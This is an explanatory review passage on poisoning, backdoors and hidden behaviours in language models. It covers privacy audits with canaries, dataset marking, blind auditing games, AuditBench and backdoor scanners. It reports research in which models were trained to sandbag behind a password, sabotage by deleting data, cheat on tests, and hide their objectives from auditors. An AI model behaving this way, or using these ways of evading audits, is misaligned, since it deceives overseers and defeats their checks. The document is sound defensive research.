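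The team also built an automatic check that compares a model's statements with a database of established medical relationships. It caught 91.9% of the harmful content, but nearly one in five of the passages it flagged was a false alarm (81.3% precision). An auditor could use such a tool to screen many answers, but would need people to review the flagged ones before plotting a dose curve.

Fine-tuning can produce such a curve with less compute. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses 6,000 medical questions, each with a correct answer and a subtly harmful one. The researchers raise the dose, or share of harmful answers, by swapping correct answers for harmful answers to the same questions, so the questions and the number of examples stay the same. Each larger dose includes all the harmful answers from the smaller ones. They fine-tuned a Qwen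 model at eleven doses from 0% to 100%.

The researchers repeated training with a second seed only at the 75% and 100% doses, but an auditor most needs to know the noise at low doses, where the effect is likely to be small. The lowest dose above zero was 1%, or 60 harmful answers, which is a thousand times the lowest poison rate in the vaccine experiment. A curve from this design would therefore be of little use for estimating the effect of traces of misinformation in pretraining data. The design is better suited to measuring what happens when a noticeable share of a small fine-tuning set is bad.

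## How is poisoning used to check privacy and trace the use of data?

Poisoning is an established way to measure privacy risk. Researchers insert a record into the training data, train the model, and test whether they can detect the record's presence from the finished model. If they can, the model may also reveal information about real people in its training data. Dataset owners can use a similar method to find out whether a developer has trained a model on their data.

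Researchers insert records called canaries into training data to check privacy or trace the data's use. A canary only has to be recognisable after training, whereas the poison in a backdoor test has to change what the model does for its users.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that adding or removing any one person's record hardly changes the probability of any outcome of a training procedure. As a result, nobody who studies the finished model can be confident that a particular record was in the data.

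Formally, let M be a training procedure that involves some randomness, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The parameter ε limits how much more likely one record can make any outcome. If ε is 1, the record can make an outcome at most about 2.7 times as likely, and if ε is 4, at most about 55 times. The parameter δ is a small allowance, such as 0.00001, for rare outcomes that break this limit.

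A guessing game makes ε easier to interpret. Someone flips a coin to decide whether to include a record in the training data, and an attacker guesses the result from the trained model. If δ is zero, the attacker can be right at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε) of the time, which is 50% for ε = 0, 73% for ε = 1, 88% for ε = 2 and 98% for ε = 4.

Ordinary training doesn't guarantee differential privacy. The usual way to get that guarantee is DP-SGD, which modifies the standard update rule by limiting the size of each example's gradient (clipping) and adding random noise to every update. A proof then gives an upper bound on ε, but this bound may be higher than necessary, and the code may not do what the proof assumes. An audit instead gives a lower bound on ε.

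### Turning training runs into a lower bound

The auditor trains many models with the inserted record and many without it, then applies the same test to each, such as flagging a model if its loss on the record is below a threshold. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share flagged among models trained with the record, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share flagged among those trained without it.

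Now let S be the set of all models that the test would flag. The two rates are then the two probabilities in the definition, so a differentially private procedure must satisfy

TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ.

Rearranging gives the lower bound:

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR).

Suppose the auditor trains 1,000 models with the record and 1,000 without it, and the test flags 400 of the first group and 20 of the second. With a negligible δ, the estimate of ε is ln(0.40/0.02) = ln 20, or about 3.0. Because both rates come from limited samples, the auditor uses the Clopper-Pearson method to calculate confidence limits for each. It gives a lower limit of about 0.37 for the TPR and an upper limit of about 0.031 for the FPR. Each limit has at most a 2.5% chance of being wrong, so the auditor can state with 95% confidence that ε is at least ln(0.37/0.031), or about 2.5.

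That result would refute a developer's claim that ε is 1. It would be consistent with a claim that ε is 4 but would not confirm it, because a better test or a different record might give a higher bound. The test in this example missed 60% of the models trained with the record but still produced strong evidence, because it so rarely flagged models trained without the record.

The number of runs also limits the bound an audit can establish. Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea (2020), in *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning*, calculated that 500 runs on each side can never support a bound above 4.54 at 99% confidence, because even a test with no errors in 500 runs could have a false-positive rate of about 1%. By the same calculation, a bound of 8 would require about 16,000 runs on each side.

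### Stronger poison and a false privacy claim

The bound also depends on the inserted record. Jagielski and colleagues first tried an ordinary backdoor on pictures of clothing, with a white square in the corner of the image as the trigger. With clipping but no noise, the procedure had no privacy guarantee, yet the backdoor gave a bound of at most 0.11 because such attacks rely on large gradients, which clipping removes.

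Jagielski and colleagues then designed poison that pushes the model in the direction in which the clean data varies least, so that even a small push is noticeable. On a dataset of shopping records with a proven ceiling of 4, this gave a bound of 0.46, compared with 0.04 for a standard test that inserts no poison. Overall, their bounds were about ten times better than those from earlier methods, but still about ten times below the proven ceilings. They could train hundreds of copies because their largest networks had only two layers of 32 neurons.

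They sometimes inserted up to eight copies of the poison. With *k* inserted records, the definition allows the ratio of the two rates to reach e^(*k*ε), so the auditor has to divide the bound by *k*. A backdoor that needs hundreds of documents is therefore a poor test of privacy. With the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used, even a perfect result from 500 runs on each side would show only that ε is at least 4.54/250, or 0.018. The same rule limits differential privacy as a defence against backdoors. At ε = 1, the guarantee for 250 documents allows the ratio to reach e^250, which is too large to rule out a working backdoor.

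Two years later, *Debugging Differential Privacy* (Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues, 2022) used an audit to refute a published privacy claim. The developers of a new training method had reported 98.9% accuracy on handwritten digits with an ε of 0.21, about 30 times better than the state of the art. An ε of 0.21 means that a test could flag models trained with a particular record at most about 1.23 times as often as models trained without it.

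Tramèr and colleagues trained 100,000 models with one mislabelled image in the training data and 100,000 without it. Their test flagged 4,922 models in the first group and 174 in the second, a ratio of 28. They concluded that ε was above 2.79, with a chance of error below one in ten billion. They estimated that 1,000 models would have been enough to reject the claim with 99% confidence, which would have taken about eight processor-hours.

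A mistake in the code, not the proof, made the added noise too small by a factor equal to the batch size (4,096). The method's developers accepted the finding, and the model became much less accurate with the correct amount of noise. Tramèr and colleagues knew of two similar mistakes in other privacy code, so an audit is worthwhile even when a proof exists.

The researchers tried 25 candidate images with 1,000 models each, chose the one that gave the highest bound, and used further models to set the threshold. They then discarded all of those models and trained new ones for the audit. Picking the best record and threshold on the same models that produce the final figures will overstate the leak, because chance inflates the result.

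### Auditing in one training run

Training a large language model hundreds of times for an audit is impractical. *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Nasr, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) reduced the number of training runs to two for an auditor who can observe every update. Each update provides evidence, and because the auditor knows what kind of noise the procedure adds, they can use common outcomes to infer how often rare ones occur. The method revealed bugs that earlier audits had missed.

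Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023) proved in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* that a single run is enough to audit privacy if the auditor inserts many canaries at once. The auditor prepares a set of canaries and flips a coin for each one to decide whether it goes into the training data. After training, the auditor scores every canary by how strongly the model seems to have learned it. The auditor guesses that the highest-scoring canaries were included and the lowest-scoring ones were left out, and makes no guess about those in between.

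If δ is negligible, the auditor can on average get at most a fraction e^ε/(1 + e^ε) of the guesses right. If 900 of 1,000 guesses are right, the estimate of ε is ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2, and the lower bound at 95% confidence is about 2.0.

A coin flip decided which canaries were included in the training data, so any systematic difference in scores between the included canaries and those left out must come from training. The canaries left out therefore replace a matched clean model as the basis for comparison, and the developer can audit a model they were going to train anyway.

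Steinke and colleagues tested the method on an image classifier with a proven ceiling of 4. With access to the parameters throughout training, they obtained a bound of 1.8. The canaries reduced the classifier's accuracy by less than 5%.

The gap between 1.8 and 4 is partly due to using only one run. *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett, 2026) gives three examples of procedures that provide no privacy but would look almost perfectly private in such an audit.

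- A procedure publishes one randomly chosen record in full. The auditor learns about that record but nothing about the others, so over many guesses they do little better than chance.
- A procedure publishes the whole dataset with a probability of 1% and otherwise publishes nothing. The auditor's expected share of correct guesses is 50.5%, because a single run will probably not include the disaster.
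- Each record is a 0 or a 1, and a procedure publishes only whether the number of 1s is odd. Someone who knows every record but one can work out the missing one, but the auditor doesn't know the others, because coin flips decided them.

Not guessing about doubtful canaries helps with the first problem if enough records leak badly. Repeated training deals with the second. The third, which Keinan and colleagues call interference, is the main obstacle for DP-SGD because each update sums the gradients of many examples. In their simulation of DP-SGD with 1,000 parameters and a proven ε of 2, the average bound was 0.49 with one canary per parameter and 0.62 with eight, but adding many more eventually made it worse.

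To fix this, they tell the auditor the correct answer after each guess, so the auditor can subtract the effect of canaries already guessed. In a simplified test, this gave higher bounds, which kept improving as the team added canaries. With or without this change, a high bound from a one-run audit is sound evidence of a leak, but a low bound is only weak evidence of privacy.

### Canaries in language models

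A canary in text can be simple. *ContextLeak* (2025), which audits prompts rather than training, uses random characters, rare words and false statements, such as that the sun rises in the west. The choice of canary makes a large difference to an audit. In *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models*, Panda, Tang and colleagues (2025) attributed the weakness of earlier language-model audits to basic canaries. On a model with 0.5 billion parameters, a test that wrongly flagged 1% of other records recognised 49.6% of the inserted ones when it used their canaries, compared with 4.2% for an earlier design. For a model with a theoretical ε of 4, they obtained a bound of about 1.

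Complete nonsense is not always the best canary, because a model may need many repetitions to learn it. In *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 6,000 canaries at a high temperature, a setting that makes its word choice more random. The canaries looked like odd emails. The team inserted a random half of them into a collection of real company emails and fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model, on the mixture.

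Each canary's score was the amount by which fine-tuning had raised its log-probability, which corrects for how predictable the text already was. Stranger canaries were easier to recognise as training data. Moderately strange ones were better for a harder test, in which the model was given the first 50 tokens of a canary and had to complete the last 10.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend inserting canaries in the same run that produces the final model, because the audit measures the model people will use and requires no extra training. In their main experiment, canaries made up 6.4% of the training data, and the researchers suggest that a developer might use fewer to protect the model's quality.

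Publishing only the model's text, and not the model itself, reduces the leak but does not remove it. *The Canary's Echo* (Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues, 2025) showed that such text reveals information about the training data, and that canaries designed for testing a model work less well when only its output is available. Mitchell and colleagues fine-tuned a second model on 100,000 emails written by the first and tested that second model for the original canaries. They could still detect canaries and reconstruct some, but detection was much weaker than with direct access to the first model.

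Detecting that a record was in the training data is easier than getting the model to reveal it. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Noor, Lyu and Jiang, 2026) measured how many copies of an email address or phone number a model must train on before it repeats the detail when given the preceding text. The researchers inserted 800 details into the training data, each between 1 and 50 times, and fine-tuned four models with one to two billion parameters. They repeated the training with differentially private training (DP-SGD) at ε = 5.

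| Model | Fewest copies tested at which the model revealed at least half the details, without DP-SGD | Accuracy on a reasoning task without DP-SGD | Accuracy with DP-SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10 | 78.8% | 47.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 10 | 86.5% | 73.8% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 50 | 74.6% | 58.0% |
| VaultGemma 1B | Not reached (45.8% at 50 copies) | 54.1% | 32.4% |

VaultGemma's developers pretrained it with differential privacy. The privacy guarantee covers only the pretraining data, and the model still revealed almost half of the details that appeared 50 times in its fine-tuning data.

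With DP-SGD, none of the four models revealed any details in 9,600 attempts, but only 960 of these attempts concerned details with 50 copies, where a leak was most likely. The formal guarantee does not explain the lack of leaks for those details, because it applies to one training example, and for 50 copies an ε of 5 becomes 250. DP-SGD prevented leaks in these tests, but a stronger attack might still succeed. It also hurt performance, as VaultGemma scored 32.4% on the reasoning task, which is no better than guessing among the three possible answers.

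The experiment resembles a sensitivity test in which the number of copies varies. To check that differences between the details did not explain the trend, Noor and colleagues repeated the experiment in Gemma 2 with the same 50 details at every number of copies. The model output none of them after training on one copy of each, 36% after five copies, 90% after ten and 98% after fifty. Standard scores for detecting training data were poor at predicting which details the model would output, so an auditor worried about leaks of personal information should test for them directly.

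All of these audits need someone to insert the canaries before training. Otherwise, an auditor can only compare texts known to be in the training data with texts known not to be, and the two groups may differ for other reasons. *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (Cebere, Bleistein and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of books from before 2020 and after 2023. An auditor could tell these apart by their vocabulary and topics, even if the model had leaked nothing. The paper develops statistical corrections for such differences. *Privacy Auditing for Large Language Models with Natural Identifiers* (Rossi and colleagues, 2025) instead uses random strings already in the training data, such as cryptographic hashes and shortened links. An auditor can generate new strings of the same kind for comparison.

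### Marking a dataset

*Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025) presents a way for the owner of a text dataset to test whether a language model was trained on it. The owner adds a small number of specially made documents before releasing the dataset, and can later query the suspect model to run the test. The owner doesn't need access to the training process and doesn't have to retrain the model.

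The owner first picks a secret prompt and a secret response, both made of random tokens. In the experiments, the most effective way to make a model learn the response was to put the two together in the dataset, as a plain canary does. But a developer can hide this evidence by blocking the model from repeating its training text word for word. Bouaziz and colleagues therefore left the pair out of the dataset and used a computer search to produce documents that change the model's parameters in nearly the same direction as the pair would.

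Models with 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion parameters were trained on marked data. The marks made up less than 0.005% of the tokens, and the models' benchmark scores did not change significantly. To test a model, the owner enters the secret prompt and checks whether each token of the response is among the model's most likely predictions. This requires less access than most rival methods, which need the model's full probabilities, but the service must still disclose its top few predictions for each token.

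### What a match proves

The test's false-positive guarantee depends on choosing the response at random. The models in the study had a vocabulary of 49,136 tokens, so if a model's training had nothing to do with the secret, each randomly chosen token has a 20/49,136 chance (about 0.04%) of being among the model's top 20 predictions. This holds for any model, whatever else it was trained on. The number of matches then follows a binomial distribution, so the owner can calculate exactly how often such a model would match at least as many tokens as the model being tested.

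With four secret responses of five tokens each, for example, a model that wasn't trained on the data would match three or more of the 20 tokens less than once in ten million tests. For the 1.4-billion-parameter model, Bouaziz and colleagues calculated a probability of about 10^−55 that such a model would match as many tokens by chance. An existing method for detecting training data gave much weaker evidence when they applied it to 1,000 actual training texts, with a probability of 0.025. That method also has to assume that the comparison texts are similar to the training texts in every other way.

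The guarantee holds only if the owner fixed the secret before querying the model. Otherwise, they could look at the predictions and choose a secret response that matches them. An owner who expects a dispute could leave an encrypted copy of the secret with a third party before releasing the data. They also have to count every test. If they check 1,000 models and accuse any whose result had a probability below one in a million of occurring by chance, the chance of at least one false accusation is up to 0.1%.

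A match is very strong evidence that the marked documents influenced the model. It does not show whether the developer used the whole dataset, whether they had permission, or how they got the documents, which may have come from a copy someone else published.

The absence of a match is much weaker evidence than a match, because the developer may have removed the marks without knowing about them. Bouaziz and colleagues ran a standard quality classifier on their marks, and it rated all of them as low quality. They also inserted some marks more than once, and many developers delete duplicates. They did not test whether the effect survives post-training.

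In these experiments, the marked dataset was the model's entire training set. If a developer mixed a marked dataset into a collection a hundred times larger, the marks would fall from 0.005% of the training data to 0.00005%. They might still work, as simple backdoors do at very low poison rates, but the study does not test this.

The method also has practical limits for the owner. It cannot protect a dataset that is already public. The owner has to know which tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) the developer will use, and has to train a model to design the marks. That model need not be the same size as the developer's. Marks designed with the 1.4-billion-parameter model worked better on the smallest model (a false-positive probability of about 3 × 10^−11) than marks designed with a model of the same size (about 8 × 10^−4). The largest training runs in the study took 128 processor-hours,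 which a company or university could afford more easily than an individual author could.

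## Can planted backdoors show whether auditors would find a real one?

Planted backdoors can show that an auditor misses things. Finding them is weaker evidence that the auditor would find a real backdoor, because how researchers implant a behaviour strongly affects how easily auditors find it. The same problem applies to the many tests that use other hidden behaviours, such as a bias with no particular trigger.

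### How a blind test works

In a blind test, the organisers know what they planted and the auditors do not, so the organisers can count misses. If they include models without the planted behaviour, they can also count false alarms. A test needs both counts, since an auditor who flags every model will never miss a planted behaviour.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to seek high scores from reward models, the systems that score answers during training, and to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams found the objective. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) adds that one of the teams' techniques was a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into recognisable features. Four teams are too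 few to estimate a success rate reliably, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 19% to 99%. The test also had no decoys, so it could measure only misses, not false alarms.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included decoys, and the auditors did much worse. Sandbagging means performing below one's real ability on a test. The organisers gave the auditors two models that sandbagged unless the prompt contained a password, and three benign models. Each sandbagger had to score at least 10 percentage points higher with the password on at least one task, to prove that it had the hidden ability. The benign models had to score within 5 points of the models they came from, but they could have harmless oddities that might look suspicious.

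In the first phase, the auditors had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and examine the models' internal activity. They flagged all three benign models and missed one of the two sandbaggers, so they classified one of the five models correctly. In the second phase, they had 80 more hours and could also train the models. They classified two of the five correctly, the same number they would have got right by flagging every model without testing any.

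The study's most useful technique was fine-tuning a model on a single correct answer from the test. This restored the full performance of both sandbagging models, but it sometimes improved benign models too, so it is better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it.

Anthropic's auditors had more success against models that did not try to hide. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code. An automated agent generated about 2,100 test conversations with these and two benign models, and a human auditor had two hours to study the results. The auditor classified all five models correctly. Someone guessing by coin flip would do so 3% of the time.

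The agent's reports and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The conversations contained clear evidence against the other two, but the agent's summaries of thousands of conversations left it out. The human found it by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores.

Tests with human auditors are hard to repeat, because a team can't retake a test once it knows the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes AI agents that can start afresh each time. A single agent solved the test by Marks and colleagues in 13% of runs, and a system that combined the findings of many agents solved it in 42%. Tools for reading the model's internals and searching its training data were key to success. The researchers had used the same test while developing the agents, so the agents may do worse on a new problem.

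### AuditBench: 56 models with hidden behaviours

AuditBench uses such agents to compare auditing tools on many models. Sheshadri and colleagues gave each copy of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations or favouring one country's interests. They implanted each behaviour in some copies by training on 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated it, and in others by training on 40,000 synthetic documents that described it.

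The resulting models often confessed when asked directly, so the team trained them not to, again using two methods. The first trained the models only on answers without a confession. The second, KTO, also used confessions as examples to avoid. Combining the two ways of implanting a behaviour with the two ways of preventing confessions gave four models for each behaviour, 56 in all.

An investigator agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could always chat with the model, and in most tests it had one additional tool. At the end of each run it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. The table shows some of the results over all 56 models.

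| Additional tool | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| A helper model writes many openings of documents for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| A helper model makes the target write the user's messages in many conversations | 53.2% |
| A helper model writes the first words of many of the target's answers | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| None | 35.5% |
| Summaries of conversations from another auditing agent | 30.9% |
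| Changing the target's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The best tools all used only the model's inputs and outputs. Tools that read or changed the model's internals helped mainly with one of the four versions, the models trained on documents but not with KTO, where they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On KTO-trained models, they lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points.

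Some tools produced useful evidence that the agent failed to use. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that just reproduced the expected test results. The sparse autoencoder pointed to features connected with competitive programming, but the agent then asked generic questions about puzzles and code. In two thirds of the runs where the agent could ask the target to continue a document without a helper, it never tried. A benchmark that grades only a tool's output would have missed both failures.

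How the models were trained strongly affected the agent's success. Averaged over the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models trained on documents without KTO, but in only 22.2% on models trained on conversations with KTO. On the latter, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

One likely reason is that models trained on documents have learned text that states the behaviour, so an auditor can recover it by having them continue a document. With a helper, this worked in more than 80% of runs on such models, whichever method the team had used to discourage confessions. Models trained on conversations have only seen demonstrations of the behaviour. KTO makes auditing harder still because it penalises confessions directly.

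These rates measure only how often the agent found the planted behaviour. Every model had one, and nine wrong guesses did not lower the rate if the tenth was right. An auditor who reported ten suspicions about each new model, most of them wrong, would be much less useful than the success rate suggests.

### Microsoft's backdoor scanner

The AuditBench agent has to work out what is wrong with a model. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), which Microsoft released in February 2026, presents a scanner that looks for a trigger instead. The scanner needs the model's files, but it requires no further training and no prior knowledge of the trigger or the planted behaviour. It relies on backdoored models' tendency to memorise their poisoned examples, and it works in four steps.

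1. **Extracting training data.** The scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue. It repeats this with 510 different settings for choosing the next token. Backdoored models often respond with poisoned training examples, trigger included.
2. **Finding repeated fragments.** The scanner groups similar outputs and keeps pieces of text that recur within a group, much as biologists search for recurring patterns in DNA.
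3. **Testing candidate triggers.** It cuts these fragments into sequences of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, puts each in front of ordinary prompts, and measures the effect on the model.
4. **Deciding.** It takes the ten most suspicious candidates and checks whether any of them substantially changes what the model writes.

The third step uses three signs of a trigger. A language model has an attention mechanism, which sets how strongly each token influences the processing of later ones. In a backdoored model, the prompt pays little attention to the trigger, as if the model processed the two separately. The trigger also makes the output more predictable, because the model is heading for the planted response. And it makes the model's normal answer less likely. The scanner combines these signs into a score for each candidate *x*,

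L(*x*) = γ·A(*x*) + δ·H(*x*) + ζ·D(*x*),

where A is the average attention from the prompt to the candidate, H is mainly the unpredictability of the output, and D is the log-probability of the normal answer, scaled for its length. The weights γ, δ and ζ are fixed in advance. Lower scores are more suspicious.

A candidate trigger does not have to match the real one exactly. In some models, even one token of the real trigger often activated the backdoor. An attacker could prevent this by training the model to ignore near-matches.

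Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models, most of which they had poisoned themselves. The models had 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models (88%) in which the trigger produced a fixed sentence, and five of the six in which the trigger made the model write insecure code. Because the second group had only six models, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate runs from 36% to nearly 100%.

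None of the 13 clean models set off the test for fixed sentences, but with so few models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 21% (the 95% upper limit). Someone scanning thousands of public models would need a much lower limit.

The scanner did better than two earlier detectors on 12 backdoored versions of Llama 3.1 8B. It detected 83%, compared with 77% for BAIT, which searches for a fixed planted output, and 42% for ICLScan, which must be given the planted behaviour. The lead over BAIT on these models is too small to mean much, but BAIT cannot search for insecure code.

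The scanner missed some backdoors because the trigger was not among the repeated fragments, and others because the trigger was among them but did not reach the top ten. Microsoft adds that the scanner may miss triggers that developers insert to mark a model as their own. It is also designed for fixed-string triggers, so it may not find one that depends on the context or takes many forms, such as the ordinary file paths in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*.

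All the backdoors came from fine-tuning, which puts the poison in the same chat format as the marker in the first step. A web page that poisons pretraining contains no such marker, and its text is a tiny part of what the model has learned, so the scanner might fail to extract the poison even if the backdoor works. Bullwinkel and colleagues did not test backdoors planted in pretraining.

### Detecting poison without a trigger string

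Two methods from late 2026 try to detect hidden behaviours without searching for a trigger string. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) looks for poisoning that affects a whole task. For example, a poisoned model might mention the same country whenever a user asks for a poem. The method compares the fine-tuned model with the original model and needs only their outputs, including the probabilities of the most likely next tokens.

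First, the method gives the original and fine-tuned models prompts from 141 kinds of task and selects the three tasks on which their predictions differ most. Ordinary fine-tuning also changes predictions, so a large difference alone does not mean poison. The method therefore collects 90 answers per selected task and reports poison if a word or phrase appears in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's answers and never in the original model's.

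In the main experiment, Sun and colleagues fine-tuned 108 copies of Llama 3.1 8B, each on 1,000 clean examples and 10, 30 or 50 poisoned ones. The method identified the right task for 56 of the models, but many of the 108 rarely showed the planted content. Among the 53 that showed it in at least 60% of their answers, the method identified the right task for 45. This rate is higher partly because the two 60% thresholds match.

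It flagged one of 30 clean models. Without comparing the answers with the original model's, the second step caught 107 of the 108 poisoned models when the researchers told it which task to examine, but it also flagged at least one task in 28 of the 30 clean models.

When few models are poisoned, even a low false-alarm rate can mean that most flagged models are clean. Suppose 100 of 10,000 fine-tuned models contain a successful attack and the method performs as it did here. It would catch about 85 of the 100 but also flag about 330 clean models, so only about one in five flagged models would be poisoned.

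The method also depends on its list of tasks. When Sun and colleagues removed the poisoned task from the list, the method classified 100 of the 108 poisoned models as clean. It also did worse when the clean training data was more varied. With 40 or 100 clean tasks instead of 20, it found the right task in at most two of 12 models, down from eight, because the clean tasks filled the shortlist. Testing ten tasks instead of three restored the eight correct results, but generating the answers took 3.3 times as much compute.

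Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, use a model's speed of learning as evidence. They fine-tune it on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour but update only a small, randomly chosen fraction of its trainable parameters. A model that already has the behaviour in some hidden context should learn to show it openly with fewer changes than one that does not. They measure this with the ratio

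R = (score after training a fraction *p* of the parameters) / (score after training all of them),

where the score is how strongly the model shows the behaviour on new prompts. The fraction has to lie in the right range. If it is too small, no model learns anything, and if it is too large, every model learns the behaviour.

In Kane and colleagues' first test, five models misbehaved only when their instructions implied that nobody would review the answers. Ten kinds of prompting attack failed to distinguish these models from matched clean ones, but limited fine-tuning succeeded for all five behaviours. It also distinguished seven smaller AuditBench models (14 billion parameters) from the model they came from. These seven had learned from conversations and had KTO training, the combination that was hardest for the AuditBench agent. But Kane and colleagues chose models that already showed their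 behaviour clearly in suitable contexts, and their method tests for a behaviour the auditor already suspects, whereas the AuditBench agent had to discover it.

| Method | What the auditor needs | Result on models with hidden behaviour | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner | Model files | 36 of 41 fixed-sentence backdoors | 0 of 13 clean models |
| Sun and colleagues' comparison | Outputs of the model and its original; a list that includes the poisoned task | 45 of 53 successful attacks | 1 of 30 clean models |
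| Kane and colleagues' fine-tuning | Ability to train the model; examples of the suspected behaviour; something to compare with | Separated all 7 AuditBench models tested | Rate not measured |

Each method was tested on a different kind of hidden behaviour, so the rates don't rank the methods, but they do suggest which method suits which situation. Of the three, only the scanner can examine a downloaded model without an original version or a prior suspicion. Kane and colleagues' method can confirm that a suspicion is worth pursuing, but it does not reveal what triggers the behaviour.

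### Backdoors that no test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves that some backdoors cannot be detected by any practical test. The first proof uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. An attacker can turn any model into one that misbehaves only on inputs with a valid signature. An auditor who can only query the model cannot forge a signature, so they have practically no chance of finding an input where the backdoored model behaves differently from the original.

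This assumes that the signature scheme is secure and that the auditor has realistic computing power. It also assumes black-box access, since an auditor who could inspect the model might notice the part that checks signatures.

A second proof covers auditors who have the parameters and the training data. It applies to a simpler type of model, which transforms its input in fixed random ways and learns only how to combine the results. An attacker who controls only the random choices can plant an undetectable backdoor in such a model, again under standard cryptographic assumptions. The proof does not extend to language models trained in the usual way.

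In both cases the attacker is the person who trains the model. Someone who poisons web pages controls neither the training program nor its random choices, so the proofs do not mean that backdoors from poisoned data are undetectable. But if auditors distrust the developer and can only query the finished model, they cannot rule out every backdoor, however well their methods work on planted ones.

### Do planted behaviours resemble real ones?

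Researchers call models with planted behaviours "model organisms", by analogy with the mice and fruit flies that biologists study in place of humans. These models are useful for testing auditors only if the planted behaviour resembles a real one in the ways that affect detection, and there are reasons to think it could be either easier or harder to find.

Planted behaviours may be too easy to find. Most come from a short round of fine-tuning on a single subject. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that this leaves strong marks in a model's internal activity, even while the model processes unrelated text. An AI agent could use those marks to work out the subject of the fine-tuning in 33 test models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Ordinary post-training uses much more varied data and should leave weaker marks. A method that does well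 on narrowly trained models may therefore be detecting the narrow training, which a real backdoor need not involve.

These tests may also be too hard. Taylor and colleagues trained their models directly to underperform, so the models had no need to reason about it in writing. A model that began to deliberately underperform without such training might explain its plan in its written reasoning, where an auditor could read it. But it might resist the auditor's attempts to expose it, which their models did not do.

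Implanting a behaviour can also damage a model in ways that affect the audit. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, compared two models that each showed the same planted behaviour 71% of the time. One repeated itself in ordinary conversation, and its planted behaviour was harder to read with the logit lens, a tool that translates a model's intermediate calculations into words. Across 19 test models, the logit lens worked better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge (correlation 0.76). A tool that fails on a damaged test model could therefore still work on a healthy one.

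Szablewski and colleagues ran the most direct test of how much the implanting method matters. They gave small models one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They implanted each quirk using up to seven methods and adjusted the training so that the quirk appeared about equally often with each method. Differences in detection were therefore unlikely to come from how strongly a model showed its quirk.

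Detection still varied widely. When the researchers trained a quirk in directly, an activation oracle, which is a language model trained to describe another model's internal activity, led to the right quirk in 41.1% of cases on average. When they trained other models on the answers of these quirky ones, a process called distillation, the rate was 16.3%. The ranking of training methods by how easily their quirks were detected also changed with the quirk, the detection tool and the underlying model. Shuffling the training data made little difference for the one quirk they tested this way, so chance is unlikely to explain the pattern.

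The usual advice had been to mix in unrelated data to hide the marks of narrow training, and *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces* also recommends this. Szablewski and colleagues found it unreliable. In eight comparisons with the activation oracle, mixing made the quirk clearly harder to find in two, easier in two, and made little difference in the other four.

A more promising approach is to plant the behaviour the way ordinary training might. When the team built a quirk into the model's original preference-training data, the result was often among the hardest to detect, and the oracle succeeded in only 10.8% of cases. This method requires the developer's data and a rerun of preference training. Distillation from a model with separate preference training took far fewer resources, and the oracle succeeded in 6.0% of cases. Both kinds of model are harder to audit, but that doesn't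 necessarily make them more realistic tests.

Wang and colleagues propose checking each test model before using it. It should show the planted behaviour, retain its general abilities, and otherwise write and process text much like the original. If it has drifted too far, the organisers can average its parameters with those of the original model:

W = (1 − *q*)·W_original + *q*·W_trained.

A value of *q* just below 1 keeps most of the planted behaviour, and a lower value brings the model closer to the original. These checks guard against damage, but passing them does not make a planted backdoor typical, because a real backdoor might come from careless training that damaged the model.

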